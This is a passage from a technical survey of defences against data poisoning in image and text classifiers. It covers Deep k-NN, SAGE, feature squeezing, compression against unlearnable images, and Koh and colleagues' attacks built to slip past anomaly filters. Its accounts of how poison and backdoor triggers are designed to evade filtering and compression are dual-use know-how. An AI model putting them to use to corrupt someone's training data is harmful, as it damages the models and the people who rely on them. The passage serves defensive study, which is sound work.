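The centroid filter is the sphere defence applied to the network's features. It did nearly as well as Deep k-NN against the convex polytope attack but removed twice as many clean images.

In both tests, the network that supplied the features had been trained only on clean data. This is realistic for a defender who fine-tunes a trusted model, but one who trains from scratch on suspect data has to get the features from another source or accept that poison may have influenced them. Peri and colleagues also expected the defence to do worse against attacks whose poison doesn't gather around the target, and they called for attacks that adapt to the defence.

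### Choosing k for the vote

Suppose m poisoned ships surround the target frog, with clean frogs all around them. Each poisoned ship has m − 1 poisoned neighbours that share its label. The frogs outvote them only if they fill more than half of the k places, which requires

k > 2(m − 1)

With five poisoned examples labelled ship, k = 7 gives four votes for ship and three for frog, so the poison stays. At k = 8 the vote is tied and the poison still stays. At k = 9 frog wins by five votes to four, so the filter removes the poison. Peri and colleagues recommend a slightly safer rule, k > 2m, where m is the number of poisoned examples. The training set must also contain at least m clean frogs, or the poison will outnumber them however large k is.

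A very large k removes clean images instead. If every class has N images, a clean frog has at most N − 1 neighbours of its own class, and any others come from other classes. In the worst case, those others all belong to one class, such as deer, and the frog loses the vote once k exceeds 2(N − 1). The vote can therefore guarantee a good result only if m, the number of poisoned images, is smaller than N, because otherwise no k satisfies both limits.

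The experiments support this. With five poisoned images and 50 images in each class, the defence reached nearly its full success rate at k = 10. Test accuracy fell slightly once k passed twice the class size, and sharply once it passed four times. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class, which can be done without knowing how many images are poisoned. With k = N, the frogs can outvote a cluster of up to about half the size of a class.

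Unequal classes make the vote less reliable. When the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, more attacks succeeded because there were too few clean images to outvote the poison. Copying images in the small class until it matched the others made the defence nearly perfect again. However, Peri and colleagues tested this only with the target in the small class. If the poison is labelled as the small class, copying that class would copy the poison too.

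### Bullseye Polytope

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) presents a stronger version of the convex polytope attack. The older attack stops once the target is just inside the group of poisoned images, so a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can leave the target outside the group. Bullseye Polytope keeps the target near the centre.

They tested it against Deep k-NN with 50 targets and eight kinds of network, again with 50 fine-tuning images per class. The table gives the attack success rate.

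| k | 5 poisoned images | 10 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

By the counting rule, the defender needs a k above 8 for five poisoned images and above 18 for ten. The attack stops working at almost exactly those values. A defender who followed Peri and colleagues' advice would have chosen a k between 50 and 100 and stopped the attack in both cases. At k = 22, the filter also removed about 21 clean images, or 4% of the data, whether there were five poisoned images or ten.

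When the poisoned images outnumbered the clean images of the target's class, most of them passed the vote and the attack still worked. The defence also did worse when the target belonged to none of the classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, as targets that the model should classify as ships. There were no clean flowers to outvote the poison, and the other neighbours split their votes among several classes. At k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The defence stopped it completely only when k was above 150, three times the class size, and then it also removed 45 clean images.

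The centroid filter was far worse at handling extra poisoned images. With 25 poisoned images, removing 40% of the training data lowered the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%.

None of these attacks was adaptive, because Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence. They suggest that an attacker who knew about it could win the k-NN vote by adding more poisoned images close to the existing ones.

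### SAGE: a vote among verified examples

Deep k-NN judges each example by a vote among its neighbours in the same suspect data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the vote from a small trusted set of examples that an expert has checked, including some poisoned ones. In the paper's main tests, this set holds 22 images from the training data: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and two poisoned ones.

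They first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate set of images in 100 classes, so that images of the same class get similar representations. To do this they split each batch of images into two parts and predict the classes in one part from their similarity to images in the other. Poison detection then uses the same calculation. The score of a suspect image is

score = Σⱼ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sⱼ)

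where sⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, measured by the angle between their representations, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, learned in training, controls how much the closest images dominate. The filter removes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, and an image has similarity 0.6 to both poisoned references and 0.4 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned reference then has about 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, so the score is 0.57 and the filter removes the image. If the image's similarity to the poisoned references were 0.5, the score would be 0.27 and the filter would keep it.

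The clean references need to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, the filter removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when every class was represented. (Their main results imply 350 to 500 clean removals for the same attacks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

### A comparison with 500 poisoned images

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other defences on CIFAR-10. They ran the other defences themselves, so the results depend on how well they configured them. They put 500 poisoned images into the training set of 50,000 and set k to 5,000, the number of images in each class, for Deep k-NN.

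Two of the attacks, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, targeted a model whose feature network was already trained. The third, gradient matching, targets models trained from scratch. It alters images so that training on them changes the model's weights in much the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would.

The table includes EPIC, a defence that repeatedly drops isolated examples during training. It measures isolation by how each example would change the model. Each range in the table covers three limits on how much the attacker could alter an image, with 20 trials at each limit.

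| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Of these, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None | 0 | 0 | 15–35% |
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 221–303 | 34–115 | 0–10% |
| Feature collision | EPIC | 9,190–9,196 | 374–454 | 0% |
| Feature collision | SAGE | 769–995 | 490–497 | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | None | 0 | 0 | 95–100% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Deep k-NN | 252–406 | 65–219 | 0–20% |
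| Bullseye Polytope | EPIC | 9,237–9,290 | 427–481 | 0–15% |
| Bullseye Polytope | SAGE | 832–858 | 496–500 | 0% |
| Gradient matching | None | 0 | 0 | 75–100% |
| Gradient matching | Deep k-NN | 205–242 | 19–56 | 5–10% |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | 5–10% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 827–897 | 480–496 | 0–5% |

SAGE caught nearly all the poison and removed at most 2% of the training set. Each row covers only 20 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is a single trial. The defences can therefore be ranked by their totals but not by single rows. Over the 180 trials, the attacks succeeded 128 times with no defence, 15 times with Deep k-NN, and once or twice with SAGE.

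Between 46% and 91% of the images that Deep k-NN removed were clean, but this was about 187 clean images each time, less than 0.4% of the data. EPIC, by comparison, removed up to 40% of the training set.

### When removing some of the poison is enough

Deep k-NN caught on average only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisoned images, yet most of the attacks failed. One possible reason is that it caught the images the attacks depended on. With k = 5,000, the vote would have removed all 500 if they had been among clean images of the target's class. The ones it missed had probably stayed close to their own class, where they would have less effect on how the model classifies the target. The filter also caught more of the poisoned images when the attacker could alter them more, as one would expect if larger changes bring them closer to the target.

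Some attacks also depend on every poisoned image. In tests by Peri and colleagues, randomly removing 10% of the data stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks. Each attack used five poisoned images and had a 41% chance of losing at least one, so losing one may often have been enough to stop it. Some of these attacks may instead have failed because results vary between training runs. Bullseye Polytope was harder to disrupt. With k = 8, the filter removed an average of 5.7 of ten poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 58% to 31%.

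Against that background, the gradient matching results look too good. At the smallest limit, Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, but the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%. EPIC discarded 39% of the data and caught 58 poisoned images, while discarding the same amount at random would have caught about 194. The poisoned share of the remaining data therefore rose from 1% to 1.4%, yet the attack success rate again fell to 10%.

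The accuracy figures suggest another explanation. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% without a defence to 89.7% after Deep k-NN removed 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images shouldn't lower accuracy by five percentage points. The filtered models may have been trained differently in some other way, and that could have weakened the attack too. A control that removed the same number of images at random would help to settle this, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

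They also tested Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. SAGE removed 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack works only if a large enough share of its poison remains. But the fall was from six successes in 20 trials to two, and the success rate rose to 50% with another defence in the same test. Accuracy again differed strangely, at 61.7% after SAGE removed 187 images and 55.8% after Deep k-NN removed 220.

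Removing only some of the poisoned images is unlikely to stop a backdoor attack, since half of them were enough for the attack to work in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Han and colleagues didn't test Deep k-NN on backdoors, but they tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoor attacks. SAGE lowered the attack success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, with little loss of accuracy. One competing defence, FLARE, lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, but the resulting models classified only about half of the clean images correctly.

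### Finding verified poison

The defence needs 22 verified images, including two poisoned ones that the defender has to find. When 1% of the training set is poisoned, an expert who makes no mistakes would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of this kind of poison. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections. A company investigating a known incident might find them sooner, because it knows which input the model got wrong. The clean references must also be free of poison, and the experiments don't test what happens if one isn't.

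Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on SAGE but didn't run any. An attacker could make the poison less similar to the verified poison or more similar to the verified clean images. They argue that this would be difficult without access to the feature network, and that even an attacker with access wouldn't know which images the defender had verified.

The attacker could also make the poisoned images differ more from one another, which requires no knowledge of the network or the verified set. Two verified examples would then reveal less about the rest, but each poisoned image would probably do less damage. Han and colleagues consider this attack the more fundamental threat and propose measuring the trade-off in future work.

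## Feature squeezing: coarsening the inputs

The k-NN defences decide which examples to keep or relabel. Feature squeezing keeps every example but coarsens it, for instance by rounding each pixel to one of a few shades, which may remove small alterations. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, designed it to counter adversarial examples rather than poisoning. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, without touching the training data.

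A defender can apply the same coarsening to training images. This has worked well against some poison that relies on faint patterns, but it can't correct a wrong label. An attacker who expects a particular kind of compression can also design a pattern that survives it.

### The original detector

Xu and colleagues compare the model's output on the original input with its output on squeezed copies:

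1. Run the model on the original input and record the probability it gives each class.
2. Make one or more squeezed copies and run the model on those.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Flag the input if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a model gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the image. The defender sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceed it, and doesn't need examples of attacks to do this.

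The detector used three kinds of squeezing. Reducing the colour depth leaves fewer shades and removes many small changes. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes large changes to isolated pixels. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

The table shows the results against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

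| Data set | Squeezing used | Successful attacks detected | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Half of the inputs in these tests were attacks. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag about 58 ordinary inputs for every attack it caught.

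Some results were much worse than the averages. The detector caught only 21% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 by the fast gradient sign method, an early, simple technique that changes every pixel by the same amount. Xu and colleagues suspect that these changes are too large for squeezing to remove. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) had similarly found that JPEG compression often reversed small changes made by this method but failed as the changes grew.

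### How rounding can enlarge a change

To reduce a pixel to b bits, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, the defender computes

squeezed value = round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With three bits, this means multiplying by 7, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 7. Eight shades remain, spaced 0.143 apart.

| Original pixel | Altered pixel | Change before rounding | Values after rounding | Change after rounding |
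|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.429 and 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.521 | 0.031 | 0.429 and 0.571 | 0.143 |

In the first row, both values round to the same shade, so the change disappears. In the second row, the values lie on either side of 0.5, where the rounded shade switches, so the change grows to more than four times its original size.

If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 0.03 crosses one of these boundaries about 21% of the time. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.143, so rounding concentrates the alteration in about a fifth of the pixels but leaves the average change at 0.03.

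Rounding works much better when few pixels lie near a boundary. In MNIST, most pixels are almost black or almost white. With one-bit colour the only boundary is at 0.5, so rounding removes even a change of 0.3 if the pixel started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Against one strong attack, one-bit rounding raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

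Colour photographs lose more information. On CIFAR-10, four-bit colour lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 93.1%, and 2 × 2 median smoothing lowered it to 89.3%. The model in these tests was trained on unsqueezed images, so one trained on squeezed images might lose less accuracy.

### Attackers who expect the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the squeezing. Their attack searches for a small alteration that still fools the model after squeezing. They sampled 100 test images from each data set. The attack succeeded against the settings in the table below on every sampled image that the model had originally classified correctly. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

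| Defence | Distortion on MNIST | Distortion on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer shades (1 bit and 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (3 × 3 and 2 × 2) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Reducing the number of shades forced the attacker to make larger changes, but He and colleagues still considered them small. Median smoothing didn't make the attack any harder. The CIFAR-10 images that got past the combined detector had an average score of 0.168, lower than the average of 0.225 for unaltered images, so tightening the threshold to catch them would also have rejected many ordinary inputs.

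Xu and colleagues replied that He and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the detector with a looser threshold. With their own model and a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076, the attack succeeded on 68% of MNIST images. They also objected that the attacker could change pixels without limit, which often produced unrecognisable digits. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%.

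They then tried making the one-bit cutoff random, so that the attacker couldn't know exactly where each pixel would switch from black to white. When the attacker could change the image by any amount, this reduced the attack's success from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%, though with larger and more visible changes.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same models and thresholds as Xu and colleagues. They used standard attacks rather than designing a new one around the squeezing, and raised a setting that makes the model more confident in its wrong answer, so that the answer was more likely to survive squeezing. The table shows one of these attacks against the CIFAR-10 detector.

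| Confidence setting | Success when any wrong class will do | Average largest pixel change | Success when aiming for the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.033 | 0% |
| 30 | 78% | 0.073 | 6% |
| 50 | 96% | 0.130 | 94% |
| 70 | 100% | 0.243 | 100% |

The original evaluation had used a setting of 10. Its high detection rates therefore depended partly on weak attacks.

These results are consistent with only part of the reply by Xu and colleagues. On MNIST, the attacks that nearly always succeeded changed some pixels by more than 0.8, far above the proposed limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, however, a repeated version of the fast gradient attack got past the detector every time while changing no pixel value by more than about 0.07. The detector is therefore unreliable for colour images, even against attackers who make only small changes.

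None of this directly tests squeezing as a defence against poisoning. An attacker at test time can keep adjusting one input until a finished model gets it wrong. A poisoner has to influence a model that the defender hasn't trained yet, and may not know the model's design. So neither the detector's early success nor its later failure shows whether squeezing training images works. But a poisoner who knows the compression method can also design perturbations to account for it.

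### Squeezing a training set

To counter poisoning, the defender squeezes every training image and trains the model on the squeezed images. This requires no anomaly score or threshold, and the defender doesn't have to work out which images are poisoned.

Squeezing is most likely to help against clean-label poison, because the attacker makes small changes to the inputs. If the attacker has instead relabelled a picture of a dog as a cat, a coarser picture of the dog still has the wrong label.

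A visible backdoor trigger may also survive. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on a dark background, and the defender applies a 3 × 3 median filter. The window around each corner pixel of the square contains four white pixels and five dark ones, so the corners turn dark. The other five pixels stay white because their windows contain at least six white pixels. The poisoned images now share a white plus sign, which a model can learn just as easily as the square. Reducing the number of shades would leave the white square unchanged.

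Faint patterns can survive rounding too, if they repeat across a class. Suppose an attacker adds 0.03 to the same pixel in every picture of a dog. After three-bit rounding, that pixel doesn't change in most pictures and rises by 0.143 in the others. If the original values are spread widely, the pixel's average over all the dog pictures still rises by about 0.03. A model trained on thousands of pictures could still use this difference to recognise the class, so the defender may need a squeezing method that removes the pattern.

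### Images made unlearnable

The best evidence for squeezing training data comes from unlearnable examples. These are images with faint perturbations that prevent a model from learning anything useful from them. Image owners often add the perturbations to stop companies from training on their images without permission. This is technically an indiscriminate poisoning attack, with the company as the defender.

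*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) explains why such small changes can do so much damage. The perturbations give each class a distinctive pattern, simple enough that a linear classifier could separate the classes by the patterns alone. The network learns this shortcut instead of the content of the images. Ordinary images don't contain the pattern, so the network fails on them.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated linearly separable patterns and added one to every training image. The attack worked on several standard image sets, which shows that linearly separable patterns are enough for an attack to succeed. It also worked when they added the patterns to only some of the images.

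When the attacker has perturbed every image, a filter can't help because there are no clean examples to keep. Squeezing can still recover useful information from the images. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested simple compression against 12 methods of making images unlearnable. On CIFAR-10, models trained on the compressed images averaged 81.73% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

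That is a large recovery, but the accuracy is still about 13 percentage points below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model reached after ordinary training. The comparison is rough because the networks and training may differ, and it doesn't separate the effect of any remaining poison from the effect of losing image detail.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 75, on the usual scale up to 100, left accuracy stable for models trained on clean images and raised it by 38% on average for four kinds of unlearnable images. Mild compression therefore seems to do little harm, although stronger compression may remove details the model needs.

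### Greyscale or JPEG

The best kind of compression depends on the perturbation. Converting an image to greyscale removes colour differences. A common formula calculates the grey value by adding 29.9% of the red value, 58.7% of the green and 11.4% of the blue. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker who adds 8 to the blue channel alone raises the grey value by only 0.9, while adding 8 to all three channels raises it by 8.

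JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, so it can break up a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel, but a faint blue tint over the whole image would largely survive. A defender who doesn't know how the images were altered may have to try several methods and compare the resulting models on a trusted set of clean images. Poisoned images are unsuitable for this comparison because a model that has learned the added pattern or tint as a shortcut will score well on them.

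*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines what JPEG compression does to the perturbations. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object or style from a few pictures, and artists can poison their pictures to prevent it. In 50 poisoned images, the changes to the pixels clustered around two values. After compression at quality 25, they were spread around a single value, much like random error, and were much less useful to the attacker. Compression also brought the generator's internal representations of the poisoned images closer to those of clean images.

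### Perturbations that survive compression

An attacker can include compression when designing the perturbation. This is difficult with standard JPEG because it rounds numbers, so a small change before rounding often has no effect afterwards. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* therefore uses a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 75. The perturbations worked about equally well when the defender chose other quality settings or didn't compress the images.

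Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied low-pass filtering, a more general form of squeezing that removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. They found that several earlier kinds of unlearnable images stopped working after filtering, because most of the useful perturbation was in the fine detail.

Their own method spreads the perturbation over both fine and broad patterns. At each design step, it removes a random band of detail and adjusts the perturbation so that what remains still prevents learning. It also adjusts the broad patterns so that their effect on a classifier is closer to that of the fine ones. No pixel changes by more than 8/255. Models trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images stayed close to random guessing even after low-pass filtering.

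The high accuracy that Liu and colleagues recovered in 2023 may therefore not carry over to the newer perturbations. They tried some adaptive poison and judged that it did not fully overcome their defence, but the later methods do considerably better against the kinds of squeezing they were designed for.

One advantage for the defender is that the perturbations are fixed once the attacker has published the images, so the defender can try new kinds of squeezing on the images for as long as they remain useful. This helps only if the defender notices that something is wrong and has enough trusted images to measure an improvement.

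### Evidence on backdoors and targeted attacks

Direct evidence for squeezing is much thinner on backdoor and targeted poisoning, because the experiments with unlearnable images measure only overall accuracy.

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that earlier backdoor attacks with invisible triggers failed when the images went through lossy compression, which permanently discards detail. One of these attacks remained highly vulnerable to a second round of compression even when the attacker had added the trigger before the first round.

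The researchers then designed an attack that uses compression. It compresses the poisoned images at a quality that varies by region, and the ordinary images at a uniform quality. This attack remained much more effective when the images were compressed again with JPEG, though its success depended on the quality setting and the attacker's choice of regions.

These results support squeezing as a defence against invisible triggers whose designer didn't anticipate it. They don't show that squeezing only the training set is enough. Compression can stop a backdoor by weakening the trigger during training or by damaging it in the input meant to activate the backdoor. Measuring how much protection the first effect gives would require compressing only the training images and then testing the trained model on intact triggers.

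The argument for squeezing against targeted clean-label attacks is mostly indirect. Squeezing could undo some of the small changes that attacks such as feature collision depend on. But tests of Bullseye Polytope with partial filtering showed that an attack can succeed even when only some of its poisoned images keep their effect. A defender who relies on squeezing should therefore measure the attack success rate with and without it.

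## Attacks designed to pass the filters

A poisoner who expects the defender to compress images or filter the training data can design examples that get past that defence. Koh and colleagues tested such attacks on five filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used.

That result is strong evidence against relying on a simple filter to protect a linear classifier, at least when the classes overlap. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the same kind of attack barely harms them even when the defender has no filter.

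### The contest

The defender runs one filter and then trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The filter is the sphere, slab, loss or k-NN defence (with k = 5), or one based on singular value decomposition (SVD). Each filter computes its scores from the poisoned data and removes the most anomalous 5% of each class.

The attacker can add poisoned examples amounting to at most 3% of the number of clean ones. The attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender will pick. An attack therefore has to work against all five filters, and it is scored by the test error it causes against the filter that stops it best.

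The attacker adds 124 poisoned messages to 4,137 clean Enron emails. A filter then removes about 213 of the 4,261 messages, so it could remove all 124 poisoned ones and about 89 clean ones.

### The SVD defence

The SVD defence assumes that clean examples vary in only a few main directions. It finds the directions that account for most of the data and scores each example by the part they leave unexplained:

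SVD score = ‖x − Px‖

Here Px is the combination of the chosen directions that is closest to x. Koh and colleagues used the fewest directions that left at most about 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained.

Suppose there are 100 clean examples with two features, all at (3, 3) or (−3, −3), so one direction, the diagonal, accounts for them completely. An attacker adds three examples at (3, −3), at right angles to the diagonal. They contribute 2.9% of the total squared length, so the filter still uses one direction and gives each of them a score of 4.2. If the attacker moves them further out, to (5, −5), they contribute 7.7%, so the filter uses a second direction and every example scores 0.

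Moving the poison outwards thus helps it past the SVD defence, though it makes the sphere defence more likely to catch it.

### Putting the poison in one place

In the SVD example, the poison passes because it all lies in the same direction. Grouping poisoned examples also works against the k-NN defence, because six of them at one point are one another's nearest neighbours. It works against the loss defence because fitting a feature that many examples share reduces the training loss more. All three filters adapt closely to the data, so a small group of poisoned examples can change what they accept.

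Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the poison in a few places doesn't make an attack on common linear classifiers less effective. It could have done so if the most damaging poison had to be spread out.

Their theorem covers two-class models trained with the hinge loss or the logistic loss. If some set of poisoned examples leads to a particular model, then a set of the same size or smaller leads to exactly the same model using only two distinct examples, one in each class. The theorem has two conditions:

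- The examples the filter accepts in each class form a convex set, which means that every point on the straight line between two accepted examples is also acceptable.
- The set of acceptable examples stays fixed when the attacker rearranges the poison.

The proof is simplest for the hinge loss. At the end of training, the weights θ̂ satisfy

λNθ̂ = Σ yᵢxᵢ

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, N is the number of training examples, and the sum covers the examples with a positive loss. (Examples exactly at the point where the loss reaches zero need a little more care.) The poison can influence the model only through what it adds to this sum.

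Two poisoned examples labelled positive, at (1, 4) and (3, 0), add up to (4, 4), and so do two copies of their average, (2, 2). Because the training loss is convex, any poison that gives the same sum leads to the same model. If the filter accepts both original examples, the first condition guarantees that it accepts their average too. The attacker can therefore replace all the positive poison with copies of its average, and do the same with the negative poison, which leaves two distinct examples.

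With the logistic loss, examples that the model fits badly affect the weights more, so the attacker has to use a weighted average. The number of copies may also be a fraction. For a hinge-loss classifier with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct examples are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits.

The second condition doesn't quite hold in practice, because the defender fits the filter to data that includes the poison. This matters little for the sphere and slab defences, because replacing examples with the same number of copies of their average doesn't move the class centroids. The SVD and loss defences usually filter poison less strictly when it is grouped. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee that grouped poison will pass, so Koh and colleagues had to test whether it did.

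### Treating the limits as constraints

Grouping poisoned examples together doesn't get them past the sphere and slab defences. With 3% poison, the attacker can shift a centroid only slightly, so an example far outside the limits stays outside. Koh and colleagues therefore searched for the most damaging poison among the examples that both defences accept.

The poison moves the limits a little, so an attacker can recompute them and search again. On Enron this added only a few percentage points to the error, and limits computed once from the clean data worked nearly as well. Recomputing mattered more on the handwritten 1s and 7s with 30% poison, where it increased the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points. That was still far below the 39 points that Steinhardt and colleagues achieved by rotating the slab.

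Text gives the defender some extra protection because word counts must be whole numbers. Suppose an attacker's calculation gives 1,000 words a count of 0.5 each, and the class average for those words is close to zero. The poisoned example lies √250, or about 15.8, from the centroid. After rounding each count at random to 0 or 1, about 500 words have a count of 1, and the distance grows to about 22.4. A sphere filter with a radius of 20 would accept the fractional example and reject the rounded one.

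Earlier attackers allowed for rounding by keeping their poisoned points well inside the sphere, which weakened their attacks. Koh and colleagues instead included the expected effect of rounding in the constraint, which raised the error on Enron by a few percentage points.

### Three ways to search

Poisoned examples affect the test error only through the model that the defender trains on them, so an attacker would have to train a model on each candidate set to measure its effect exactly. Koh and colleagues tried three ways to avoid this.

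The influence attack improves the poisoned examples in small steps. At each step, it estimates how a slight change to an example would alter the trained model and, in turn, the test loss. The method works for many kinds of model and for targeted attacks, but it is slow and can settle on a poor solution.

In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model, then looks for poison that would make training produce it. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that a solution to a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy. The chosen model should make many errors on the test set but still fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise 3% poison could not outweigh the clean examples.

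The min-max attack builds on the one Steinhardt and colleagues used for their certificates, which looks for the highest-loss examples that the filter will accept. Koh and colleagues also required the poison to have a low loss under a bad model chosen in advance.

This requirement gets the poison past the loss defence. Suppose a poisoned example carries a positive label. The clean model gives it a score of −1, so its hinge loss is 2, while the attacker's chosen model gives it a score of 0.9, so its loss is 0.1. A defender who computed its loss with the clean model would probably remove it. But the loss defence uses a model trained on the poisoned data. If the attack works, that model is close to the chosen one, so the example's loss is close to 0.1.

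An attacker who instead kept the poison's loss low under the current model at every step would make little progress, because examples that a model already fits well hardly change it. Choosing the final model first avoids this problem, but the poison keeps a high loss if training produces a different model.

### Results with 3% poison

The table gives the test error against the most effective of the five filters. The attacker computed the limits once, from the clean data.

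| Attack | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On the Enron test set of 1,035 messages, the min-max attack raised the number of mistakes from about 30 to about 245. The KKT attack did nearly as much damage in far less time, so a lack of computing power would not stop an attacker who had the necessary information.

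The attacks were much less effective on the image sets. On Dogfish, the influence attack raised error from 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3%. It had almost no effect on the handwritten 1s and 7s, which is consistent with the certificates for that data. But with all ten digits, the min-max attack raised error from 7.5% to 13.7% despite the loss defence, and to 15.2% despite the sphere defence.

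Attacks without these improvements did much worse. On Enron, the basic influence attack kept its poison within the sphere and slab limits but could not push error above 10%, because the poison was scattered and crudely rounded. The loss defence held the min-max attack to 10% error when the attack did not require its poison to have low loss under a chosen model. An attack that only flipped labels raised error by about 2 percentage points, although it faced only the sphere defence. This suggests that controlling the features matters more to an attacker than controlling the labels.

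### How 3% poison can add 21 percentage points of error

A classifier that made as few mistakes as possible on its training data would be much harder to poison. Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, and the best clean model makes 300 mistakes on the clean data. Even if that model gets every poisoned example wrong, it makes 600 mistakes in total. The classifier chosen after poisoning therefore makes at most 600 mistakes, so its error on the clean examples is at most 6%, up from 3%.

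Ordinary training has no such limit because it minimises the hinge loss, which can be very large for a single example. Koh and colleagues suggest using a loss with an upper limit instead, but this makes training harder, and an attacker might be able to steer it towards a poor solution.

They doubt that better anomaly detectors would be enough. Even if a defender could perfectly recognise plausible examples, an attacker could choose only plausible examples that all skew the data in the same direction.

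### What each filter contributed

Koh and colleagues also examined how much each filter restricted the influence attack. They found the sphere defence essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can use extreme examples to change the model in almost any way.

The slab defence reduced the error by a few percentage points on every data set. On Dogfish with 1% poison, error reached 8% when the attacker could ignore the slab defence and 5% otherwise. The loss defence reduced the error on Enron by a few points because of the rounding. The k-NN and SVD defences added almost no protection.

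This ranking applies to grouped poison. The k-NN and SVD defences may still be useful against an attacker who scatters the poison, or against accidental errors in the data, which are unlikely to cluster.

### Stronger regularisation can help the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights, generally raised test error on Enron under the sphere defence, even though regularisation limits how much any one example can change the model. They kept the poison the same and varied the defender's penalty from a tenth of the value the attacker expected to ten times that value. The filter removed the same examples each time, so the difference came from training.

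The proposed explanation is that a heavily regularised model can't fit both the clean examples and the poison, so it fits the clean examples worse. If the attacks had depended on overfitting, stronger regularisation should have reduced the damage.

When the penalty is very strong, the weights are so small that every example has a positive loss and stays in the sum in λNθ̂ = Σ yᵢxᵢ. Suppose the clean examples give an average yᵢxᵢ of length 1, because most of their variation cancels out. Poison amounting to 3% of the clean data, with vectors of length 40 pointing the opposite way, contributes 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is enough to reverse the weights. With a weaker penalty, clean examples that the model already fits well drop out of the sum, while those it gets wrong remain and counteract the poison.

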